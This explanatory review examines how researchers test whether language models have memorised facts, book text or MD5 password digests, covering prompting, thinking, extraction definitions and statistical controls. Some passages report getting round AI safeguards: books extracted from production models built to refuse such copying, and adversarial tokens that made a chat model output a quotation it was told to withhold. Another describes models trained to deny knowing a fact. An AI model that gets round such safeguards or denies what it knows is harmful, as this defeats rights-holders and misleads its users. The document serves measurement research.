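The model was more confident after the correct token than after the other one in 60.0% of cases for Gemma 3 12B, 64.2% for Qwen 2.5 7B, 65.0% for Llama 3.1 70B and 66.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. Confidence means how strongly the model favoured particular tokens as it wrote the rest of the answer. If the cue only narrowed down the possible answers, the model should have been equally confident after either token, and these figures would be at the chance level of 50%.

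The correct token was no more likely than the wrong one to make a model change its answer. Llama 3.1 8B changed 74% of its answers after the correct token and 78% after the wrong one, but it differed in how confidently it continued after each. Without a cue, it got 15.3% of these questions exactly right. Choosing the more confident of the two continuations raised this to 25.3%, and always using the correct token raised it to 30.1%.

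These results show that the models were using more than the type of answer and its first letters. The effect is modest, since the models were more confident after the wrong token in at least a third of cases. The results also do not show that a model had stored the particular fact, because the researchers matched the type of answer and the probability of its first token but could not match how well the two complete answers fitted the question. A model that vaguely associated the 1900 Olympics with France would be more confident about Paris than London, even if it had never learned which city hosted them.

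Sok and colleagues also compared the cue with reasoning. They let Llama 3.1 8B reason through each question 16 times. At least one attempt was right for 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all errors. They took at least one correct attempt as a sign that the model had encoded the fact, and attributed this criterion to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. But that paper excluded thinking from its test of encoding because reasoning can produce a correct answer even when the model hasn't stored the fact. The model could therefore often reach the cue-corrected answers without the cue, but some may have been inferences or lucky guesses.

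### Does a correct completion prove that the fact was stored?

Guessing is also a problem for WikiProfile, because its completion prompts are about 100 words long. That much context may help the model retrieve a memorised fact, but it may also narrow the possibilities enough that a guess is likely to be right. If a model correctly guesses a fact from the article and then fails the questions, the benchmark counts the fact as encoded but not recalled, so guessing would inflate the number of recall failures.

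Cao and colleagues found that adding a relevant passage before a fill-in-the-blank sentence helped BERT mainly when the passage contained the answer. When they blanked out the answer, the passage still helped if BERT could work out the missing word from the rest of it. Today's models are far better at such inferences.

To prevent guessing in WikiProfile, Gemini 2.5 Pro was instructed to reject completions that were too easy. One example to reject was a sentence placing the Strait of Hormuz next to Iran, because the strait's Persian name, given just before, makes the answer obvious. An example to accept was about a stadium in Athens that was abandoned, refurbished and then used for the opening and closing ceremonies of the "first modern Olympics", but a person who had never heard of the stadium could probably guess that. The study does not measure how often a model would succeed without having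 seen the fact.

Gemma 3 1B, the weakest model, encoded only 14.3% of the facts, which suggests that most of the articles did not give the answer away to a model of that size. A stronger model would guess better, but we don't know by how much. We could find out by using articles about events after a model's training, as Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues did with passages from Wikipedia.

With thinking, models recovered far more of the facts that passed the encoding test than of those that failed it, which is some evidence that the test detects stored facts. This is not conclusive, because a fact that is easy to guess from an article may also be easier to reach by reasoning.

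If a model completes a digest from its first few characters, there is much less doubt that it has memorised the digest, because it cannot guess the rest as it might guess Paris from P.

But the percentages from these studies probably don't carry over to digests. Facts in the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles are likely to appear on many other pages in different words, whereas a rare password's digest may appear only in copies of one list. A model is less likely to encode such a digest, and the lack of varied wording probably widens the gap between completing it and answering a question about it.

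## Can a model find the missing cue for itself?

A model that cannot recall a fact when it must answer at once may succeed after writing some text first. A model predicts each token from the text so far, including what it has already written, so its thinking can supply the cue that the question lacked. For example, a model asked for the digest of "password" might first write `password:` and continue from there. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, leading models needed thinking to recall 10–20% of the facts in WikiProfile.

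It is not obvious why thinking should help with questions like these, since there is nothing to work out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested two explanations: that thinking gives the model more computation, and that it brings up related facts.

### The same model with and without thinking

The study used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all answer with thinking switched on or off. The weights are the same in both modes, so differences in what the model has stored cannot explain a difference in accuracy. Half of the 2,000 questions came from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions. The other half came from EntityQuestions and followed four templates, such as "Who is the author of [X]?", with answers that are hard to guess. The models had no access to a search engine.

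The researchers sampled 100 answers to each question in each mode and estimated pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets of questions. Allowing more attempts did not close the gap between the modes and often widened it. In some cases, thinking nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's score on SimpleQA-Verified. The researchers concluded that thinking recovers answers that a model would hardly ever produce without it.

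Some of the extra answers may have been lucky guesses. One question asks what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, and a model that tries a different recent year each time will soon hit the right one. Thinking also helped with the questions about authors and spouses in EntityQuestions, where luck is a less likely explanation.

To compare models, the researchers calculated the percentage improvement at each k from 1 to 100 and averaged the results, giving more weight to larger values of k. Weaker models improved more, partly because the same gain is a larger percentage of a lower starting score.

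Breaking questions into steps does not seem to explain the gains from thinking. About 90% of the questions in SimpleQA-Verified involve a single step, and thinking did not help more on the questions labelled as needing several steps or reasoning, though there were too few of those for a precise comparison.

### Thinking without content

The researchers then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. Compared with no thinking, this raised the accuracy of single answers from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so being in thinking mode does not explain the whole improvement.

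The likely reason is that a model does some computation at every token and later tokens can use the results, so more tokens before the answer allow more computation. But on SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew only until the text reached about 2,000 tokens, and began to decline at about 4,000.

On the question about Pennington, the model answered 2019 without thinking and 2018, the correct year, after thinking. Its thinking only restated the question and planned a web search that it could not carry out. The model also answered 2018 when given filler of the same length, but answered wrongly when given a single "Let me think."

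Filler never matched real thinking across the whole range of k, but it came close for single answers. Real thinking scored 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, after the researchers dropped a few questions from each set. For somebody who asks only once, most of the benefit of thinking may therefore come from the extra computation.

### Related facts as a cue

In its thinking, Gemini tended to list possible answers, mention related facts or describe a search. It rarely produced a chain of reasoning. To test whether the facts themselves helped, the researchers used another model to extract them, then removed any that repeated the question or stated its answer. They gave the remaining facts to Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking switched off.

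The model did considerably better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. It did better still when the list of facts replaced its thinking, and on EntityQuestions it did as well as with its full thinking. Gekhman and colleagues call the effect factual priming, by analogy with how one idea makes related ideas easier for people to recall.

The list could still mention the right answer in another context, so the model may sometimes have picked it from there. When the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer, the benefit shrank, but the list still worked considerably better than meaningless text.

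When asked to name the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, the model wrongly answered Jitari Malla. With thinking on, it listed ten kings and correctly named Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then removed the statement that he was the tenth and gave the rest of the list back to the model with thinking off, and it again answered correctly. When they replaced the list with meaningless text, it named the seventh king.

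The names of the first nine kings probably worked like a prefix from the training data, where Birendra would normally come next in lists of Nepal's kings. They may also have helped the model count. Either way, the model wrote the useful context itself.

Models do not always use this ability fully. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four models trained to reason and found that they answered factual questions more accurately when told to think step by step, an instruction they do not need for mathematics. Training that rewards correct answers to factual questions also improved their recall.

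### When the model's own facts are wrong

False statements in a model's thinking can also lead it to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash with a search engine to check the facts in 100 samples of thinking for each question. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts were correct, but 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

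Hard questions could explain much of this, because they lead to more false facts and more wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared samples for the same question, plotting accuracy with false facts against accuracy without them. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where a slope of 1 would suggest no effect. False facts still went with wrong answers, but much less strongly than in the first comparison. The researchers did not insert false facts to test their effect, so both errors could have had a common cause, such as poor recall on that attempt.

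Choosing only samples in which every fact was correct would raise expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. This requires a way to check the facts, and one line of code can check a hash pair.

### Reciting a list or hashing guesses

Suppose a model has memorised a list of common passwords, each followed by its MD5 digest. If somebody asks which text has the digest 5f4dcc3b5aa765d61d8327deb882cf99, the model has to get from the digest to the password, the reverse of the order it memorised, and it will probably fail if it must answer immediately. If it can reason first, it can recite the list from the top until it reaches `password:5f4dcc3b5aa765d61d8327deb882cf99`, and see that the digest matches. Reciting the list only requires continuing forward from the previous lines, so the model can recall the pair without having learned to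 get from the digest to the password.

This could work for less common passwords too. If each line takes about 15 tokens, the model could recite a thousand lines in 15,000 tokens, which is long but feasible. The recitation doesn't have to be perfect, because the first eight characters of the digest are enough to identify the right line.

Alternatively, the model could guess "password", compute its digest by hand and compare the result with the digest it was given. To do this, the model needs to know how MD5 works and which passwords people tend to choose, but it doesn't need to have memorised the pair. MD5 takes 64 rounds to hash an ordinary password, so a thousand guesses would take 64,000 rounds. A model that gets each round right 99% of the time will also miscalculate the correct password's digest nearly half the time, and so reject that password.

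Both methods end with the answer "password", so a tester has to look at the thinking to tell them apart. Rounds of arithmetic suggest computation, whereas a series of complete digests with no arithmetic suggests recall. A digest that is wrong in only two or three characters must be an imperfect memory, because a mistake before the last few rounds of MD5 would scramble the whole digest.

A matching digest in the thinking can be misleading, however. The question contains the digest, so a model trying to recite a list may copy it after the wrong word, as in `letmein:5f4dcc3b5aa765d61d8327deb882cf99`, and then give "letmein" as the preimage. This is the same kind of error as stating a false fact about a king, except that anyone can detect it by hashing "letmein".

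A tester who controls the model could also replace its thinking with filler, such as "Let me think." repeated 500 times. Filler gives the model more room to compute, but the text is fixed in advance, so the model cannot write down the result of one round and use it in the next. If the model gave the right digest after this filler, the digest would almost certainly have come from memory.

### Why chat models stop completing text

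After its initial training, a model continues whatever text it receives. Post-training teaches it to reply to the text instead, which can include asking for clarification or declining to answer.

Chat software also changes the end of the prompt. It puts the user's message between special markers and then adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn. If a user sends `password:5f4dcc3b`, the model has to predict how an assistant would begin a reply to that message, rather than what comes after the final b in a list of passwords. It may therefore explain that this looks like part of an MD5 digest, even if it has memorised the other 24 characters.

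Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, showed that this can hide memorised text. They asked ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5 Turbo, to continue a sentence about the number of staff at the BBC. It apologised and said the user hadn't provided the complete information, but the researchers later found that it had memorised the passage.

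They collected 50 million tokens of ChatGPT's replies to requests of this kind and checked them against nine terabytes of text from public training datasets. Only 0.02% of the tokens belonged to a copied passage of at least 50 tokens, compared with at least 0.85% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model not trained for conversation. By this test, ChatGPT appeared to have memorised very little.

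Under other conditions, the same chat model produced memorised text about 150 times as often. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 different passages, including a bitcoin address and web addresses with random parts, which the model could not have guessed. If its output followed the same pattern as that of an open model they had studied more fully, ChatGPT had memorised hundreds of millions of 50-token sequences.

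They then took the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had produced, removed the last 50 tokens of each, and gave it the rest to complete. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly, while GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct completed 75%. ChatGPT had already produced these passages, so its failures were not due to a lack of memory but to the true prefix, usually a good cue, working poorly for it.

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in Llama 3.1 405B, a newer model than GPT-3.5 whose versions from before and after post-training are both openly available. They measured how much of a book the model could reproduce in runs of at least five words. Before post-training, the score was as high as 92.0%, and the longest run was 2,680 words. After post-training, scores were between 10.5% and 24.5%. Further training that did not include the tested books raised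 them to between 49.7% and 80.3%, so post-training had left most of the memorised text in place. Some five-word runs will match by chance, but this cannot account for such large changes.

### Books from production models

In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover 13 well-known books from four commercial models that had safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). The only text they supplied from each book was a short opening passage. They counted as recovered only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. The table shows their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

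| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

The settings differed between models, so the table can't be used to rank them by how much they had memorised. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first chapter, and Ahmed and colleagues point out that it may have memorised more than it produced. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced over 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

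GPT-4.1, for example, scored zero for a version of the opening of *A Game of Thrones* that had the right characters and events but different sentences. The text still shows considerable knowledge of the novel. A digest has no plot, so a model that has kept only a general impression of a digest can at best write a plausible 32-character string.

All four models failed to continue the opening of a control novel published after their training. They also failed on *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel that appears in a widely used collection of training texts. The result was the same for a book that the models had never seen and one that they may have seen but could not reproduce.

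An empty reply can be a sign that a model has memorised a text. Liu and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro often returned no text, only a notice that it had stopped to avoid reciting a named book. The filter could detect the book only because the model had started to reproduce it.

### What does "I don't know" show?

A chat model asked for the preimage of 5f4dcc3b5aa765d61d8327deb882cf99, the MD5 digest of "password", might reply that hash functions cannot be reversed. This statement is common on web pages about hashing, so a model could write it whether or not it had memorised the digest and its preimage. Cook (2019) makes this general point in *reversing an md5 hash* and prints that digest on the same page, so a model could learn both there.

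A reply of "I don't know" would be better evidence that a model lacks a fact if models could tell in advance what they can recall. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic studied this with two measures. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to its own proposed answer being correct, and P(IK) ("I know") is the probability it assigns to being able to answer a question at all. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they found useful signals from larger models "when queried in the right format". A model's estimate of its own knowledge therefore also depends on the prompt.

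Later work found that models tend to be overconfident about what they can do. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would solve each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would not. Newer and larger models were generally no better at making this distinction, except among the Claude models. In another experiment, tasks were chosen so that the models would fail half of them. The models still predicted success more than half the time, even though they could see their earlier results.

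These tests measured programming rather than recall. Barkan and colleagues also mention earlier work that included trivia questions, where models predicted their own performance about as well as people did, or better. If models are also overconfident about facts, then when unprompted they should wrongly claim to know something more often than they wrongly claim not to. Post-training can change that balance by teaching models to decline to answer.

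Models may also have no special access to their own memory. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict which exam questions each would get right. Each model predicted the other's results about as well as its own. A model may therefore answer "I don't know" when asked about an obscure digest because the question looks hard, whether or not the digest is in its weights.

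*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found much the same for behaviour in general. When models were given the exact test questions, their predictions of their own behaviour correlated with what they did at only 0.24. When they were given a record of their past behaviour instead, the correlation was 0.19, while a different model predicting their behaviour from the same record reached 0.28.

A model's internal activations may contain better information than its replies. Sun and colleagues trained a probe to predict, before a model began to answer, whether it would fail a task without a tool. Given one task that the model failed and one that it solved, the probe ranked them correctly 89–96% of the time across six models, substantially better than the models' own stated judgements. The models often used tools they did not need. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks, so a model that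 calls a hashing tool when asked for the digest of "hello" may still have memorised that digest.

The benchmark mixes arithmetic, factual questions, hashes and several other kinds of task, so the probe could have learned which kinds a model usually fails. It did nearly as well within each level of difficulty, but each level contained the same mixture. A more direct test would use only digests of similar words, some memorised and some not.

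A model can also deny knowing a fact because it was deliberately trained to, rather than because it estimated its own knowledge badly. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models trained to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they know it.

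## When does the prompt give the answer away?

A correct answer is evidence of memory only if the model could not have got it from the prompt. This is a problem for the definition of knowledge in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, under which a model knows a string if somebody can extract it by interacting with the model. More exactly, a string s of N tokens is extractable from a model f if there is some prompt c for which

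s = argmax f(s′ | c), over all strings s′ of N tokens

Here f(s′ | c) is the probability of s′ after the prompt c, so s has to be the most probable continuation of its length. When s is long, there are too many possible continuations to compare, so researchers use greedy decoding or a similar method.

The definition is loosely based on one from cryptography. In a proof of knowledge, a prover convinces someone else that the prover knows a secret, such as the preimage of a digest. The prover counts as knowing the secret if an efficient procedure could obtain it by questioning the prover. That procedure starts with only public information, such as the digest, and must work for any secret of the same kind. The definition for language models is much looser, because it allows a different prompt for each string and doesn't limit what the prompt contains.

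The study notes in a footnote that many models will repeat a sentence when told to, so any sentence counts as extractable from them. Banning prompts that contain the exact string doesn't help much, because a prompt can give the string in capitals and ask for lower case. The researchers dealt with this by using only short prompts.

Cooper and colleagues tested what happens without such a limit by telling OLMo 2 32B Instruct to copy the first 50 tokens of 3,000 Wikipedia articles from its training data and 3,000 newer ones. It copied 70.1% of the first group exactly and 70.6% of the second. A tester who had tried only the first group could have concluded that the model had memorised 70% of it.

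### Counting bits

Each hexadecimal character of a digest encodes 4 bits, so we can calculate how much of the answer the prompt supplies. The prompt `password:5f4dcc3b` contains 32 of the digest's 128 bits, and the chance of guessing the remaining 96 correctly is about 10⁻²⁹.

A correct preimage usually provides far less evidence of memorisation. If the tester picks a password at random from a list of 10,000, one guess in 10,000 will be right, so a correct answer provides log₂ 10,000, or about 13 bits. A famous password provides even less. If a model with no memory of any digest answers "password" to one preimage question in ten, a correct answer for the digest of "password" provides only log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

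Repeated attempts also use up bits. If a tester tries a million prompts and reports the one that worked, a lucky success is up to a million times more likely, which removes about 20 bits. The completion of a digest still has 76 bits left after that, but 10,000 attempts use up all 13 bits of a password from the list.

Morris and colleagues use bits to define memorisation itself. They object to definitions based on output, because a suitable prompt can make a model produce almost any string, and because a model can produce some strings by working them out. Their example is a training document that asks for 2¹⁰⁰ and gives the answer, 1267650600228229401496703205376. A model that can multiply has no need to memorise those digits. They therefore compare the model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge:

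memorised bits = log₂ max(p, q) − log₂ q

where p is the string's probability under the tested model and q its probability under the reference. For a digest, q is 2⁻¹²⁸. If a model gives the right digest a probability of one half after `password:`, it has memorised 127 bits. If it gives the digest a probability of one in a million, it has still memorised 108 bits, although hardly anyone would ever see it produce the digest.

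In their experiments on ordinary text, Morris and colleagues used a larger model trained on more data as the reference. Such a model might also have memorised the digest of "password", and the formula would then give a score near zero. Digests don't need a trained reference, because every digest is equally likely to somebody who has neither seen the pair nor computed the hash.

### Controls for hash pairs

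Many correct preimages can be much stronger evidence of memorisation than one. Suppose a tester hashes 100 different passwords and asks a model for the preimage of each digest separately. A model that always answers "password" will get at most one right. A model that had the list of passwords and gave each one once, in random order, would get one right on average. Its chance of getting ten or more right would be about one in nine million.

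The tester can also change the digest in the question. The table shows what to expect from a model that always guesses "password", one that has memorised the pairs for "password" and "123456", and one that hashes common passwords until it finds a match.

| Digest in the question | Guessing | Remembering | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The digest of "password" | "password" | "password" | "password" |
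| The digest of "123456", e10adc3949ba59abbe56e057f20f883e | "password" | "123456" | "123456" |
| The digest of "password" with the last character changed from 9 to 8 | "password" | Probably "password" | No match |
| 32 random hexadecimal characters | "password" | An unpredictable word, or none | No match |

Swapping in the digest of "123456" reveals whether a model is guessing from the prompt. The crossed cues in the study of first tokens work the same way, since each cue was right for one question and wrong for another.

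Changing one character of the digest helps to separate memory from computation. No known text has the altered digest. A model that carefully computes the hash of "password" will find that it doesn't match, but one relying on memory may still answer "password" because the other 31 characters match the digest it memorised. If a model gives that answer for the altered digest but not for random ones, it has recognised the digest. Turning off thinking and tools makes computation much less likely.

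Completions need a different comparison, between the real digest and strings that the model cannot have seen. Cooper and colleagues give a general method. The tester scores the candidate string, for example by its probability after the prompt, then scores N control strings in the same way and calculates

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

A small p means that unseen strings rarely score as high as the candidate. The lowest possible p is 1% with 99 controls and 0.02% with the 5,000 Wikipedia passages that Cooper and colleagues used. The error rate applies to each string separately, so a tester who checks 1,000 unseen digests at the 1% level should expect about ten false alarms.

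Good controls are hard to find for most texts. For example, there can be no new Sherlock Holmes story by Arthur Conan Doyle to compare with the old ones. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Hunger Games* with a newer novel from the same series, but had to remove the newer novel's repeated quotations from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had probably seen. A tester can make controls for an MD5 digest in seconds by hashing long random strings. The results have the right length and characters, and no training document contains them.

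### Must the prompt be shorter than the answer?

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, propose a simple rule against copying. They define the adversarial compression ratio of a string as

ACR = tokens in the string / tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it

with greedy decoding. A training string counts as memorised if its ratio is above a threshold, which they set at 1. A prompt that tells the model to repeat a string is longer than the string, so it fails this test.

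Nobody can try every prompt, so the researchers search for short ones. They start with five random tokens and improve them with the same kind of search that Dang and Mohaisen used. If this finds a prompt that works, they repeat the search with one token fewer, and if not, with five more. A prompt found this way may not be the shortest, so the true ratio could be higher, and a low measured ratio doesn't show the model has failed to memorise the string.

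With Pythia-1.4B, 47% of 100 famous quotations had ratios above 1. So did some sentences from Wikipedia articles in the training data, mostly ones with wording that is common online. No sentences from news articles published after the model's training had ratios above 1. When ChatGPT paraphrased the famous quotations, the share fell to 11%. The researchers take this as evidence that the ratio measures memory for exact wording. But 11% would be a high false-positive rate if all the paraphrases were new, though some may have stayed close to the originals.

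The ratio can detect text that a model has been instructed to withhold. When instructed not to give famous quotations, the chat version of Llama 2 7B refused a request for one. The researchers then found a few tokens that, when added to the request, made it output a quotation beginning "Imperfection is beauty". Across five quotations, the average ratio was above 4 with or without the instruction. However, the tokens can contain part of the answer. Without the instruction, the two tokens that produced this quotation were "Iron imper", which include the start of "Imperfection".

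The researchers also tested 100 random sequences of 3 to 17 tokens and never found a shorter prompt for any of them. This offers little reassurance, because any model would almost certainly have given the same result. Pythia has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are about 50,000 times as many ten-token sequences as sequences of nine or fewer tokens. Greedy decoding produces one output per prompt, so shorter prompts can produce at most about one in 50,000 of the ten-token sequences.

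That argument doesn't hold for digests, because hexadecimal tokens carry less information than tokens chosen from the whole vocabulary. If each token of a 128-bit digest has three characters, it carries 12 bits, and the digest takes 11 tokens. A token chosen freely from 50,000 can carry 15.6 bits, so a prompt of nine tokens can hold about 140 bits, which is more than the digest contains. In principle, a prompt could encode a digest that the model had never seen and still use fewer tokens than the digest. A model may not be able to decode such a prompt, but a tester would have to check by running the same search on random hexadecimal strings.

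If the model can't compute MD5, a much shorter prompt that produces the digest would show that the model had memorised it. There are about 2⁷⁸ prompts of five tokens, so even if a tester tried them all, the chance that any would produce a particular unseen digest is at most 2⁷⁸/2¹²⁸, or about 10⁻¹⁵. Schwarzschild and colleagues mention that "count from 1 to 1000" has a very high ratio although the model needn't have memorised the numbers as a text. Similarly, a model that can compute MD5 could answer a short request for the digest of "password" without having memorised it.

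The remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson is a counterexample to the ratio. Cooper and colleagues got Llama 2 13B to produce it, although Brunson made it after the model was trained. They used a 22-token prompt to produce the remark's 23 tokens, a ratio of 1.05. A line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky that probably appeared often in the model's training data had a ratio of 1.21. The prompt for Brunson's remark contained several words from the remark, including "allowed", "worst" and "possible scenario", which the definition doesn't forbid.

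However, the counterexample needed a looser test of success. In 11 of 16 runs, the released code accepted prompts that didn't produce the target under greedy decoding. Cooper and colleagues therefore accepted a prompt if the geometric mean of the target's token probabilities was at least 90%. At 90%, the chance of sampling all 23 tokens correctly is only about 9%. A slightly higher threshold would also have excluded Brunson's remark. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest, as one possibility, requiring a higher ratio than an ordinary compression program achieves on the same text, in which case far fewer strings count as memorised.

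### What can a learned prompt carry?

A prompt is more likely to give the answer away when it consists of learned numbers instead of words. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), researchers trained a single input vector, which normally represents one token, to make a model output a chosen text. The longest text they recovered almost perfectly had 1,568 tokens. A vector of 2,048 numbers with 16 bits each has room for 32,768 bits, enough for 256 MD5 digests. If somebody trains a vector until the model outputs the digest of "password", the digest may be stored in the vector rather than in the model. How much a vector can carry also depends on the model, according to *Progressive Cramming* (2026), so a result for one model doesn't set a safe limit for another.

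Learning a prompt from some facts and testing it on others seems safer, because finding out where Dante was born shouldn't help anyone name John Donne's birthplace. In *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) tested this assumption with BERT and the fill-in-the-blank facts of Petroni and colleagues. For each kind of fact, they used up to 1,000 other examples to learn a few vectors that replaced the words of the prompt. BERT got 48.6% of the test facts right with the learned prompts, compared with 31.1% with the handwritten ones.

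They then learned prompts for a copy of BERT with random weights, which therefore stored no facts. On a slightly smaller test set, accuracy was 19.9% with this network and 50.8% with the trained BERT. The 19.9% must have come from the examples used to learn the prompts.

Most of these successes came from giving the most common answer. For example, Antarctica was the answer for 72% of the facts about continents. A simple classifier that counted words in the examples could also learn that an organisation with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA. Even with a prompt written in ordinary words, a small change can make a model give a common answer more often. BERT filled the blank after "has the position of" with "bishop" 9.5% of the time. Adding "a" raised this to 50.9%, although "bishop" was correct for only 27.3% of the facts.

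Zhong and colleagues divided the test facts into two groups to see how much of the improvement was real. They classed a fact as easy if the simple classifier could predict it, or if a version of BERT could do so after some or all of its weights were randomised and it was then trained on the examples. They classed the rest as hard.

| Type of prompt | All facts | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|---|
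| Written by hand | 31.1% | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| Collected from Wikipedia or paraphrased | 34.1% | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| Words found by automatic search | 42.2% | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| Learned vectors | 48.6% | 75.6% | 33.0% |

Automatic search raised accuracy by 27 percentage points on the easy facts but by only 2 on the hard ones, so most of the gain probably came from patterns in the examples. The learned vectors gained about 9 points on the hard facts, which is better evidence that they retrieved facts stored in BERT. BERT may also have stored some of the facts that the random network got right, so subtracting 19.9% from 50.8% doesn't give the share of facts BERT had stored.

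A thousand pairs of passwords and digests contain no useful clue to the next digest, so the model must still supply all 128 bits when given a prompt learned from those pairs. A learned prompt is more likely to give away preimages, because it could make the model favour common passwords. The tester could check for this by using the same prompt with random digests.

Another approach, used by Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025) in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, is to replace the wording with a list of examples from which the model can infer the pattern. "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein" should lead to 1879, Einstein's year of birth. The aim was to avoid prompts that contain hints. In an earlier study, for example, "is elected" worked better than "has the position of" for naming the position somebody held, but it also rules out jobs such as professor.

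The model needs enough examples to identify the question. When Einstein's year of birth was the only example, Llama 2 7B gave 2007 for the physicist Peter Grünberg, the year he won the Nobel Prize. After four examples, it correctly gave 1939. The researchers settled on lists of 50 examples and compared these lists with ordinary prompts on 12 kinds of fact. Averaged over four models, accuracy was 61% with the lists of examples and 45% with handwritten prompts. The difference was smaller, at 78% against 71%, when the models had to choose among 100 possible answers, which makes the format of the answer less important.

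In a list of 200 Nobel laureates, replacing 40 with invented people hardly affected Mistral-7B's predictions for the others. Giving 40 real laureates the wrong birth years reduced the accuracy of those predictions much more. The lists do contain some hints, since 50 birth years show roughly when the next person was probably born.

Hash pairs don't give this hint. A tester could give the model 50 common passwords with their MD5 digests and end the prompt with `password:`. The list would show that a digest comes next without revealing any of its characters, and it would look much like the files in which such pairs appear. If Mistral's results apply here, the test would work even if the model had memorised few of the 50 pairs, but all the digests in the list would have to be correct.

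### Completing text that was not in the training data

Even if the prompt reveals nothing, a model may complete a passage it has never seen. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models with GPT-2's design on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document, and recorded when it produced the next 25 exactly. A model with 1.6 billion parameters did this for 151,598 documents. The researchers then removed those passages from the data, trained a new model from scratch and repeated the test.

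When they removed only exact copies of the 50-token passages, the new model could still complete about 40% of them. The share fell to about 1% when they removed every stretch of text that had at least five consecutive tokens in common with one of the passages.

After the weaker removal, many of the surviving completions were well-known texts. One was a version of the Declaration of Independence with "(and women)" added after "all men", which the model could complete because other versions were still in the data. Liu and colleagues searched for near-copies of a few randomly chosen surviving completions and found some for each. After the stronger removal, the surviving completions were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case in which a model had creatively arrived at the same text.

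They also showed that somebody could hide a text in training data. They took recent texts of about 1,000 characters and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each, either replacing some tokens with random ones or switching letters between capitals and lower case. They could do this so that no copy shared a long run of tokens with the original. After further training on copies with about half the tokens replaced, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could complete one of the originals exactly. It had never seen that text in one piece, but the copies together contained all of it.

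Liu and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to complete a text doesn't prove that the text was in its training data, if being in the data means sharing a run of tokens with it. Cooper and colleagues reply that near-copies should count as training data too, and that the experiments don't undermine claims based on a comparison with similar unseen text. Both points seem right. The exact version of the altered Declaration was missing from the training data, but the model that completed it had learned most of the Declaration's words from other copies.

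Digests are much less exposed to this problem because they have no pattern to continue and the digest of a similar password is no help. A model could still learn a digest from a differently formatted copy, for example if the training data contained 5F4DCC3B5AA765D61D8327DEB882CF99 only in capitals. A search for the lower-case digest would then find nothing, although the model had learned all 128 bits from the training data.

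## Can any test show that a model does not know something?

Sampling from a model can show that it knows something, but not that it doesn't. A model that completes a digest at once, from a prompt that does not contain it, must have memorised the digest. If the model fails, we learn only that this prompt did not work. People noticed this asymmetry soon after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020.

*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, a blog post, describes how GPT-3 answered absurd questions seriously, saying for example that the sun has one eye, and so appeared unable to recognise nonsense. Someone at OpenAI then added a few lines to the prompt, explaining that the AI replies "yo be real" to nonsense questions and giving two examples. With a longer version of this prompt, GPT-3 correctly classified 14 of 15 nonsense questions and 29 of 36 sensible ones.

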